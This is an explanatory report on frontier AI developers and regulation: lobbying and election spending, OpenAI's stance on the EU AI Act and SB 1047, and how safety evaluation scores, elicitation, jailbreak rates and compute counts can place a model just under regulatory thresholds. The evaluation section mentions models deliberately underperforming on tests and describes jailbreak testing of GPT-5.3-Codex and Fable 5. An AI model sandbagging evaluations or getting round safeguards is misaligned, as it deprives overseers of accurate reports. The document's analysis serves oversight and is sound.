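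The fall in share prices may not have been permanent. In a later study of mutual funds, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that affected suppliers' shares recovered. Funds may have rushed to sell and pushed the price too low for a while, in which case 2.5% overestimates the lasting damage. Alternatively, investors may have begun to demand a higher return, which lowers the price at first and makes it rise faster afterwards. In that case, 2.5% would not be an overestimate.

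A lasting version of the June order would probably reduce a developer's valuation by far more than 2.5%. On average, 9.4% of the affected suppliers' customers were Chinese. The June order covered every foreign country, and about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from abroad. The Chinese listings also restricted all American sellers of the same goods, whereas the June order left Anthropic's American rivals free to take its customers.

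### Nvidia's restricted chips

A closer parallel to Anthropic's letter came in April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier export limits. It disclosed the requirement after the market closed on 15 April and expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for chips and components it could no longer use as planned.

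Nvidia's shares fell 6.9% the next day, while the Nasdaq fell 3.1%. The difference of 3.8% was worth roughly $100 billion. But Nvidia's shares usually move more than the market. With a *β* of 1.8, the abnormal fall would be only about 1.3%, or some $35 billion. The tariff dispute was also frightening investors that day, and because Nvidia is a large part of the Nasdaq, the index's fall includes some of Nvidia's own.

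Either estimate is much larger than the final charge of $4.5 billion. The charge a company announces after a new control is a poor guide to the total cost, because it covers unsold stock and purchase commitments but not future lost sales. Nvidia said it expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the following quarter alone.

By July 2025 Nvidia had become the first company worth $4 trillion. Demand elsewhere had more than offset the effect of the restriction, and the US government had said it would allow H20 sales again. As with Anthropic's flotation, a high share price afterwards does not show that the control cost the company little. China had provided about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the year before the restriction, and the company could have been worth even more with that market fully open.

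### Satellites and encryption

Some controls do most of their damage too slowly for an event study to detect. In March 1999 the United States moved American commercial communications satellites to the munitions list, under a law Congress had passed the previous autumn. Members feared that American companies investigating failed satellite launches had helped China improve its rockets. Exporters now had to meet the State Department's arms-export rules instead of the Commerce Department's more flexible ones, and the arms-export rules also covered many American parts in foreign satellites.

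European manufacturers responded by designing satellites without the controlled American parts and advertising them as free of American arms rules. American manufacturers lost market share over the following decade. The controls were only one reason, since the telecoms boom collapsed soon after they began and European companies were becoming stronger anyway. Most commercial satellites did not return to the Commerce Department's list until 2014.

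Share prices in March 1999 would have shown an investor little of what the satellite controls would cost, because the law had been public for months and the largest cost depended on products that foreign rivals had yet to design. AI developers face a comparable risk that foreign customers and governments will pay for alternatives during a control and keep using them after it ends. Customers can change AI models much faster than satellite operators can change suppliers, so a developer could lose customers sooner but might also win them back sooner.

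The encryption controls of the 1990s, which Michael cited as a precedent, were milder in that software companies could generally export encryption if they weakened it. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold Americans a version with 128-bit keys and most foreigners one with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit Netscape key in eight days with spare computers.

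In the same month, Netscape went public at $28 a share and closed its first day of trading at $58.25. Investors were evidently willing to pay a lot for a company under export controls, at least while it could still sell something abroad and its market was growing quickly. The government largely removed the limits in 2000, after software companies had complained for years that foreign competitors could offer stronger products.

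An AI order could work the same way if it let a developer sell foreigners a model with weaker hacking skills. Most customers don't need help with cyberattacks, so the developer might keep much of its foreign revenue. A bank that wanted to use the model to find flaws in its own software would have more reason to leave.

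## Comparing what developers say about regulation with what they pay for

A developer's share price can help estimate how much a rule would cost it, but doesn't show how the developer is responding. A company that stands to lose billions from a licensing bill may welcome regulation in speeches while its lobbyists try to weaken the bill. In the United States, anyone can look for evidence of this in lobbying reports, campaign-finance filings, comments to federal agencies and letters about particular bills.

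A fair comparison uses statements and spending by the same people, on the same rule, in the same period. A chief executive's general call for regulation doesn't conflict with a letter opposing one bill, unless the executive had asked for the kind of rule in that bill. A donation from a company's president shows what the president wants, which may differ from the company's policy.

### Federal lobbying reports

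Companies must report every quarter what they spend on lobbying the federal government. The law exempts a company that spends no more than $16,000 a quarter on its own lobbyists, or $3,500 on an outside firm, according to *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026). Those limits are too low to exempt much of a frontier developer's lobbying.

The second-quarter figures below come from Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Most of the half-year figures come from the Financial Times, as reported by the Norwegian site Digi.no in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Meta's third-quarter figure comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Meta's half-year figure is calculated from the 15% fall that Stan reports between the first two quarters.

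| Company | April–June 2026 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | About $13 million | $5.9 million |
| Google | – | About $6.5 million | – |
| Microsoft | – | About $5 million | – |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $3.53 million | – |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | – | – |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $2.22 million | – |

Anthropic spent nearly three times as much in the first half of the year as it had a year earlier, and OpenAI spent nearly twice as much. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years.

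*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the government watchdog POGO, puts combined third-quarter lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 23% from the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, whereas the figures in the table add up to $4.4 million, possibly because POGO also counted reports from outside lobbying firms. The 23% rise is still informative, but comparing POGO's $7.5 million with the table's $4.4 million would wrongly suggest that spending had jumped by 70%.

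These amounts are weak evidence of what a company wants. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in both periods, even though it has endorsed binding tests before release. A company that spends little may still care about regulation, because lobbying is so cheap. Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying cost about 0.02% of its revenue for that quarter.

Lobbying reports list the subjects a company lobbied on, and sometimes the bills, but not which side it took. OpenAI and Anthropic listed cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement. A company could report "defence procurement" because it wanted a Pentagon contract or because it objected to the contract's terms.

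Federal reports also leave out lobbying in Sacramento and Albany, even though the binding American AI statutes are state laws. Trade associations lobby for their members too. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted about $20 million in first-quarter federal lobbying by 11 technology companies and their associations. Checking a developer's stance on a bill therefore includes finding out which associations it belongs to and what they told legislators.

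### The two AI election networks

Election spending is easier to interpret than lobbying, because a donor has to pick a candidate. Most of the AI industry's election spending goes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates. Two networks of super PACs took opposite sides in 2026.

The super PAC network Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Another network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for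 Republicans.

Calling these the OpenAI and Anthropic super PACs oversimplifies who is behind them. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an investigation for The Intercept, describes Leading the Future's main backers as OpenAI's president and investors in the company. Their donations are evidence of what they want, but OpenAI's own position needs separate evidence. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

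Anthropic is more directly involved as a company. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave Public First $1 million. The condition keeps Anthropic's money out of campaigns, but by funding the nonprofit's other work, the donation can free up other donors' money for elections.

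### Alex Bores's primary

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Sledge found that they spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him in the June Democratic primary, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent in all primaries. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, a total nearly $2 million higher than Sledge's. By Stan's figures, the side that wanted more regulation spent almost twice as much as the other.

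Much of the money is spent opposing regulation, but these figures show that most of the money in the year's most expensive AI race was not. They contradict Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

Bores, who co-wrote a law that Leading the Future disliked, lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The group therefore didn't get an opponent of regulation in his place, but its main aim may have been to warn other legislators. Sledge describes the new AI groups as copies of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that amassed a huge fund to punish candidates who favoured rules it opposed. If such a threat works, some legislators never introduce bills they would otherwise have written, an effect that doesn't appear in election filings.

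### The November results

Both networks became much more cautious after the primaries. In late October Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where money can't change who wins but may earn some goodwill from the winner.

Its largest spending on a competitive race was the $4.8 million that two of its super PACs spent supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan also cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans supported by either AI network lost.

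Voters may have punished candidates for taking AI money. On the same day, they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But several Republicans with cryptocurrency backing also lost close races, and Republicans backed by Public First, a network that supports stricter rules, did badly too, so the losses may just reflect a poor election for Republicans overall.

Many reports of the results combined AI money with cryptocurrency money. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted $250 million from the two industries and reported that they lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of that $250 million to crypto, including $58.6 million that Fairshake spent on three losing Republicans. AI super PACs spent $79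 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's tracker.

Donations are also easily confused with spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry super PACs and "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without naming their donors. The centre campaigns for stricter election-finance law, but its figure is compatible with White's $79 million because some of the donations paid for other activities and some remain unspent. Leading the Future alone had just over $20 million left.

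Even disclosed spending can be hard to follow. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites the Intercept's finding that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to the Intercept's request for comment.

### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

Following one company through one law tests its statements about regulation much better than adding up its spending. OpenAI's dealings with the European Union are unusually well documented because a journalist obtained the records through freedom-of-information requests and published them in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023).

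In June 2022 three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels. The draft AI Act had a "high-risk" category with strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. According to the Commission's record, the employees were worried that general-purpose systems would fall into that category. An official with knowledge of the meeting told Perrigo that the employees had not said what good regulation would look like.

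OpenAI sent its answer in September, in a seven-page paper arguing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The company made several requests:

- It wanted the EU to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. OpenAI thought a duty to label such content was enough.
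- It wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions.
- It wanted to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for officials to assess it again.

The last request could have made the public safer as well as saving OpenAI money. The other two would mainly have reduced its duties.

In May 2023 Altman publicly asked the US Congress to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke licences. The same month he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, and then withdrew the threat. On 14 June the European Parliament approved a version of the Act without the amendment OpenAI had opposed. That version put "foundation models" in a separate category with fewer duties than high-risk systems, a change that OpenAI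 told Perrigo it had supported.

OpenAI said that European policymakers had asked for its views in 2022 and that it had commented on the draft as it stood then. It said it still supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now argued that OpenAI was asking politicians to regulate it and boasting about its safety measures, but refusing to let those measures become a legal minimum.

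Leufer's criticism of the 2022 paper is fair. OpenAI described its own precautions at length and then suggested that these precautions should keep its products out of the strict category. But the paper contradicts Altman's testimony less than it seems to. Altman wanted licences for the most powerful systems, and a company can consistently want that while opposing heavy duties on an older model used to write job descriptions.

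It is also hard to know how much OpenAI's lobbying achieved. The Parliament's text included much of what the company wanted, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, and legislators may have found the arguments convincing.

The final Act kept separate rules for general-purpose models and added the systemic-risk category. In July 2025 OpenAI said it would sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for meeting these rules, while Meta refused. So OpenAI opposed one regulatory category and later cooperated with a narrower one that suited its business better.

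### OpenAI and California's SB 1047

OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. In a letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI (2024) said it supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but wanted the federal government to regulate them. It argued that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with biological and nuclear risks, that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California.

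Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. This is slightly unfair, because OpenAI objected to giving California's attorney general and a new state board responsibility for developers' safety protocols. But that objection was about who would enforce the protocols, and OpenAI did not argue that any particular safety duty was unreasonable.

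The letter lists federal bills that OpenAI supported, but as the company described them, none would have placed a safety duty on it. One would have given congressional backing to the government's AI Safety Institute, another would have widened access to computing for research, and a third would have paid for AI education. OpenAI also cited voluntary commitments it had made to the White House. It was thus opposing a binding state law in favour of federal regulation that did not yet exist.

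That doesn't make OpenAI's preference for federal rules insincere, and a single national law can have advantages. But a developer that opposes a state bill on the grounds that rules should be federal should be willing to support comparable duties in a federal bill. Congress now has three such proposals, so a legislator can ask OpenAI which of their duties it would accept.

### Comments to federal agencies

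When an American agency plans a rule, it usually invites written comments from the public and must consider them. These comments are more useful than lobbying reports for judging a company's position, because companies have to state what they want and give reasons. Critics fear that companies could use the comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else has the resources to check.

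*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information for signs of this. It excludes mass-mailed comments and those under two pages, uses a language model to extract every source cited, and compares comments of equal length.

Businesses cited less evidence than any other kind of organisation. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources, a trade association about seven, and a university, government body or civil society group roughly nine. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues concluded that there was "little support" for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

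The researchers also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other organisations did, as earlier studies had found in the food industry, but they found no reliable difference. Thirty-eight organisations of several kinds, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. When businesses did cite their own research, though, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

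The study's business category covers companies of every kind, so it can't show how frontier developers behave. It also doesn't establish what effect the citations had on regulators. A company may cite little because officials already trust its expertise or because its most important evidence is unpublished. The study therefore can't distinguish a developer that withheld worrying test results from one that had little to cite.

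Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies describe their experience and their associations make the legal case. A researcher who read only a developer's own comment might therefore miss the most effective argument made on the developer's behalf.

### Influence outside the public record

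Much of companies' influence on policy never appears in a filing. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society in early 2024 about how the industry exerts this influence. The table gives the number of interviews, out of 17, in which experts identified each channel as important.

| Channel | Interviews |
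|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by presenting regulation as a gift to China | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding or otherwise influencing academics | 10 |
| Managing information, usually by withholding it | 9 |
| Status, such as officials' deference to technical experts or famous executives | 7 |
| Influencing the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

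The channels with the best public records may not be the ones that matter most. Agenda-setting, which nobody has to report, came first in this list, and donations came last. Experts might rank donations higher today, since Leading the Future did not exist then.

Most of the experts who discussed possible regulatory capture worried about weak regulation or none, and only three mentioned companies using policy against competitors. Most did not think US policy had already been captured. These are informed opinions, not measurements of influence, and none of the interviewees then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

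Wei and colleagues report that many companies which support regulation in public are "often much less supportive in private". This claim is based on two press reports, one of them by Perrigo, so it adds little to the OpenAI case. A congressional staffer told them in an interview that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Other interviewees thought large companies might have more control over what those associations say.

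In a later study, researchers looked for similar behaviour in news articles published around major AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles provide useful examples, but they can't show how common a tactic is, because journalists mostly write about the cases they uncover.

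### When developers are afraid to object

The fear of retaliation that industry representatives described in June 2026 can also make the public record misleading. According to The Next Web, an adviser who works with major frontier developers told Politico that they seemed to be "walking on eggshells".

Suppose eight of ten developers oppose a government policy, but four of them are afraid to say so. A journalist who counts public statements will find four opponents and may conclude that the industry is divided. Some of the frightened companies might even praise the policy, making the count more misleading. The most exposed companies have the most reason to stay silent, so the public record may omit the developers that the policy hurts most.

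A developer that fears the White House can still write to a California senator, as OpenAI did in 2024, at little risk. Its public position on a state bill is therefore a better guide to its views than its silence about a federal order. Trade associations also let companies complain without signing their names, as the Software and Information Industry Association did in June.

This fear may be overstated. Most of the people who described it were anonymous, and a company that wants formal rules benefits from making the informal system sound frightening. Anthropic openly disputed the government's account of the jailbreak and fought the Pentagon in court. By POGO's count, lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia also rose in the three months after the June order. The companies were still talking to Washington, though the reports can't show whether they had become more careful about what they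 said.

Filings to investors are a useful check because companies have legal reasons to disclose risks in them that they might prefer not to mention to officials. If a developer says nothing in public about a government policy but tells investors it could seriously harm the business, the filing is better evidence of the developer's interests than its silence.

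## Reading evaluation results that keep a model out of a regulated category

Lobbying records and investor filings show what a developer wants from regulators, while its safety report, often called a system card, helps determine how they treat a particular model. A developer can often report a score just below a threshold without writing anything false, because the same model can legitimately receive several different scores.

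### One model on both sides of a 50% threshold

Suppose a law puts a model in a stricter category if it succeeds at a certain cyberattack at least 50% of the time. A hypothetical model succeeds on 30% of single tries. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

where *p* is the chance of success on one try. For ten tries, that is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The developer then adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and success on a single try falls to 5%.

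| | One try | Two tries | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 30% | 51% | 97% |
| With safeguards | 5% | 10% | 40% |

A developer that wanted to keep the model out of the category could truthfully report 30% or 5%, and a campaigner who wanted it included could truthfully report 97%. A 50% threshold therefore does very little to determine whether the model is regulated unless the law also specifies the number of tries and whether safeguards are on.

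The right number of tries depends on the attack. Someone looking for a flaw in software on their own computer can keep trying, so the ten-try figure is more realistic. An intruder in a closely watched network may set off an alarm on the first failure, so the one-try figure is more relevant.

The formula also assumes that each try is independent of the others. Suppose instead that the 30% comes from a test with 100 tasks, and the model always solves the same 30 and never solves the other 70. Its score after ten tries at each task will still be 30%. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, so a reader can't reliably calculate a ten-try score from a one-try score, and the developer has to run the extra tries to measure it.

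### Did the developer test before or after adding safeguards?

A test without safeguards estimates what someone could do with the model after getting around them or stealing the weights. A test with safeguards estimates what an ordinary user could do. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that policymakers need both results, because each pair of results supports a different decision:

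| | Refuses dangerous requests | Complies with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Lacks dangerous capabilities** | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe now, but the next model will need better safeguards |
| **Has dangerous capabilities** | May be safe behind a restricted API, but not with open weights | Not safe to release without stronger safeguards |

When Bowen and colleagues surveyed developers' practice in early 2025, few companies reported results both with and without safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards on, but let customers fine-tune versions of it on unrestricted data, which made the safeguards easy to remove. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without explaining how often that version still refused. Meta published one sentence about chemical, biological and nuclear risks from Llama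 3.1, and Bowen and colleagues could not tell which version it described. OpenAI did best, with detailed results for its o1 model both before and after safeguards. These models are old now, but readers can easily check new reports for the same omissions.

Refusals can also distort capability tests. If a model answers 40% of dangerous questions correctly and refuses another 30%, a tester who counts refusals as failures will report 40%, and one who counts them as successes will report 70%. The cautious choice is to count them as successes, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a coding model released in February, explains that the company does this when it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. On one biology test, an earlier model, GPT-5.2-thinking, had refused or given a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, so its score understated its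 capability.

A developer can instead change what a model can do, for example by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. For an open-weight model, this should last longer than training the model to refuse, because users can undo refusal training but would have to teach the model the missing material themselves.

Even a real change like this can leave a model well above a 50% threshold. Suppose it cut a model's success rate on a single try from 90% to 80%. If the tries were independent, the model would still succeed at least once in two tries 96% of the time.

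### How hard did the testers try?

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do, for example by giving it better tools, more time, more tries or clearer instructions. A developer that wants a low score can get one just by ending this effort early.

OpenAI used three scoring rules for GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber skills:

- In capture-the-flag challenges, where the model hunts for a hidden piece of text by breaking into software, it had up to 12 tries.
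- In tests on known types of flaws in web applications, only its average success on a single try counted.
- In simulated attacks on a whole network, it passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 tries.

The rule for simulated attacks is easy to pass, which makes it cautious about the danger. A model that succeeds only about 4% of the time on one try has an even chance of passing. The one-try rule for web flaws is much stricter, but the reason for it is sensible. OpenAI wanted to test whether the model was consistent, because an attacker who keeps failing is easier to detect.

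The same math applies to safeguards. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to write a jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex that worked on 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests when allowed up to 200 tries at each. If every request were equally difficult and the tries were independent, a single try would work less than 1% of the time. A developer could make its safeguards look nearly perfect by reporting the single-try rate.

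A test that stops after an hour can also miss discoveries that a model would make later. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model was still making new discoveries after tens of hours of analysis and at least 50 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

Comparisons between models can mislead if the testers did not give each model the same tools. Irregular, a security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of its network-attack challenges, while the older GPT-5.2-thinking solved all of them. But Irregular ran the older model with in-house software and the newer one with OpenAI's coding tool, so the gap could come from the models, the software or both.

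A model may also deliberately perform below its ability during a test. Testers have occasionally seen signs of this, so a low score is more convincing if they explain how they checked for it.

### Who set the threshold, and when?

A score is hard to interpret if the developer chose the threshold after seeing it. Readers can look for this by checking the date of the safety framework that a report cites, and whether the developer changed the relevant wording between the test and the release.

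The choice of human comparison can also decide the outcome. Every model scored below the median expert (42%) on one of OpenAI's tests of laboratory skills, but above the median expert (22%) on a virology test. For a third test, OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert as its indicative threshold. A developer could keep a model out of a dangerous category by emphasising the first test, or by comparing the model with the best experts on every test. OpenAI did neither, and treated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in biology.

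A vague threshold gives a developer more room to decide, after seeing the results, whether its model has crossed it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic for strong elicitation in some of its tests, but urges it to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. Numerical thresholds would help outsiders check the company's decisions, but a precise number can be wrong if nobody knows how to measure the danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are no agreed methods for testing whether a model could escape control or improve itself, or even for testing its cyber and biological capabilities. The federal framework that the paper reviews would have CAISI develop these methods later, with the companies it would be evaluating.

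CAISI needs those companies' expertise. But a company that helps write a test can also steer it away from what its next model does best, so a careful regulator would want outsiders to help too.

### Does "no evidence" mean "ruled out"?

If a model fails all ten tries at a dangerous task, its true success rate could be as high as about 26%, since a model with that rate would fail all ten tries in about one in 20 such tests. After 100 failures, that upper limit falls to about 3%. A developer that reports "no evidence" of a capability after ten tries has therefore ruled out much less than one that reports the same thing after 100. Neither has shown what the model would do with better tools or instructions.

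OpenAI used three different standards of proof for GPT-5.3-Codex. On cybersecurity, it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the "High" threshold, but treated the model as High because it could not rule this out. On the ability to do the work of a mid-career AI research engineer, it said its tests ruled out High. On long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods, it said it did "not yet have evidence" of the necessary capability, and acknowledged that it lacked robust tests for this.

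The cybersecurity standard requires proof that a model is safe, while the autonomy standard requires proof that it is dangerous. If OpenAI had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it would have had to ask whether tests it considered inadequate could rule out the capability. This difference became the subject of a legal complaint.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Five days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused the company of breaking its own framework. According to the group, the framework required special safeguards to stop any model with High cyber capability from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI had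 released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the framework was meant to require those safeguards only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, which measure something related to autonomy, and OpenAI's internal experts agreed. The company did admit that its wording was ambiguous, saying in a system card note that it had "recently realized" readers might think the safeguards applied to every internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability.

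Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group said that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

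OpenAI's own report partly supports the watchdog. The company introduced GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on "long-running tasks", and wrote that its performance in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI's testers had watched it make progress for tens of hours. This does not prove that the model had enough autonomy to need the safeguards, since a model can improve at long tasks and still fall short. But OpenAI published no threshold for autonomy in the card, so nobody outside the company could tell how close the model came to needing the safeguards.

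The timing also counts against OpenAI, because it announced its interpretation in the same document as the results that depended on it. In its favour, OpenAI disclosed the problem, and a company trying to hide a violation would be unlikely to draw attention to the wording. Whether it broke the law depends on how a court would read the framework. In February the California attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation.

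Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 sets such a low bar. Developers can write almost any plan and change it later, as long as they follow it and describe it honestly. OpenAI says in its *Preparedness Framework*, the document in dispute, that it is "constantly refining" its practices. A law like this can also discourage precise promises, because they are easier to break. A developer's lawyers might prefer the qualitative thresholds that the Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to abandon.

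### Is it an update or a new model?

If a law requires full testing only for new models, a developer can avoid some tests by calling its next release an update. Suppose the threshold for regulation is a 50% success rate on a dangerous task, and a model succeeds 30% of the time in a full test. The developer then releases five updates that each add five percentage points, and dismisses each increase as too small to justify another full test. By the fifth update, the model succeeds 55% of the time and has crossed the threshold without being fully tested again. A reader should therefore ask for a comparison with the last fully tested model, which may be several versions old.

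Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the capture-the-flag challenges, but it passed 80% of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor. If OpenAI had repeated only the capture-the-flag challenges, it could have truthfully reported no improvement.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) note in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that two models that differ by a little fine-tuning usually behave alike, so regulators may waste everyone's time by requiring both to be tested from scratch, but that such models sometimes behave quite differently. The paper suggests regulating developers or whole families of models, but doesn't work out how this would apply in practice. One option would be to require a short set of tests for every update, and the full set whenever any result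 has changed by more than a fixed amount since the last full evaluation.

### How did the developer count compute?

Even a threshold that involves no capability tests leaves a developer with choices about what to count. If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a developer might use 0.7 × 10²⁶ on the final training run, 0.2 × 10²⁶ on versions it abandoned, and 0.3 × 10²⁶ to train a larger "teacher" model whose answers it used as training data. The total is 20% above the threshold, but the final run alone is 30% below it.

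Casper and colleagues would count everything. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported a direct development cost of less than $6 million, excluding the cost of the more powerful model DeepSeek-V3 had learned from. The omission was publicly known and broke no rule, but a legal threshold would give developers a reason to move as much work as possible into whatever the rules left out.

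The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommends leaving out repeated computations and abandoned versions. Leaving out repeated computations is reasonable, since redoing a calculation after a crash doesn't make a model more capable. The case for leaving out abandoned versions is weaker, because a developer that trains four versions and keeps the best has used all four to find it.

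Two other loopholes are easy to miss. If a law ignores the compute behind free, open models, a developer could publish its own half-trained model and restart the count from zero. Casper and colleagues suggest counting the compute behind anything the developer itself released in, say, the previous six months. They would also exempt work that only makes a model safer, so that developers aren't penalised for it. But a developer could then describe ordinary training as safety work, so Casper and colleagues recommend itemised compute accounts that an auditor can check. A compute figure just below a threshold should not reassure anyone if the safety report gives no such breakdown.

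### How serious was the flaw behind the June order?

The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5 was mainly about safeguards. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the technique Amazon's researchers used had exposed a flaw in those safeguards and whether it had produced anything dangerous.

According to CyberScoop, officials feared that users would jailbreak Fable 5 and reach the hacking capabilities Anthropic had described as dangerous. Amazon's report convinced them this would happen soon. David Sacks said he hoped Anthropic would fix the flaw and return the model to general release, as quoted in Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

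Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on the day of the order, gives the opposite view. The company said the technique had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Axios reported that Anthropic officials argued this did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. The company also said that testers had not found a "universal" jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of requests, in thousands of hours of testing, but that someone probably would eventually.

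Many security experts sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. According to Fortune (2026), she was one of more than 125 cybersecurity leaders who signed an open letter against the order, along with the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos. SC Media reports that the signatories asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the order. Another signatory, Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Roytburg that the normal response would be to tell the company and let it patch the flaw.

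These experts know the subject well, but many also use such models in their work and stood to lose from the order. Moussouris's opinion deserves more weight than those of most other signatories because she had seen the evidence.

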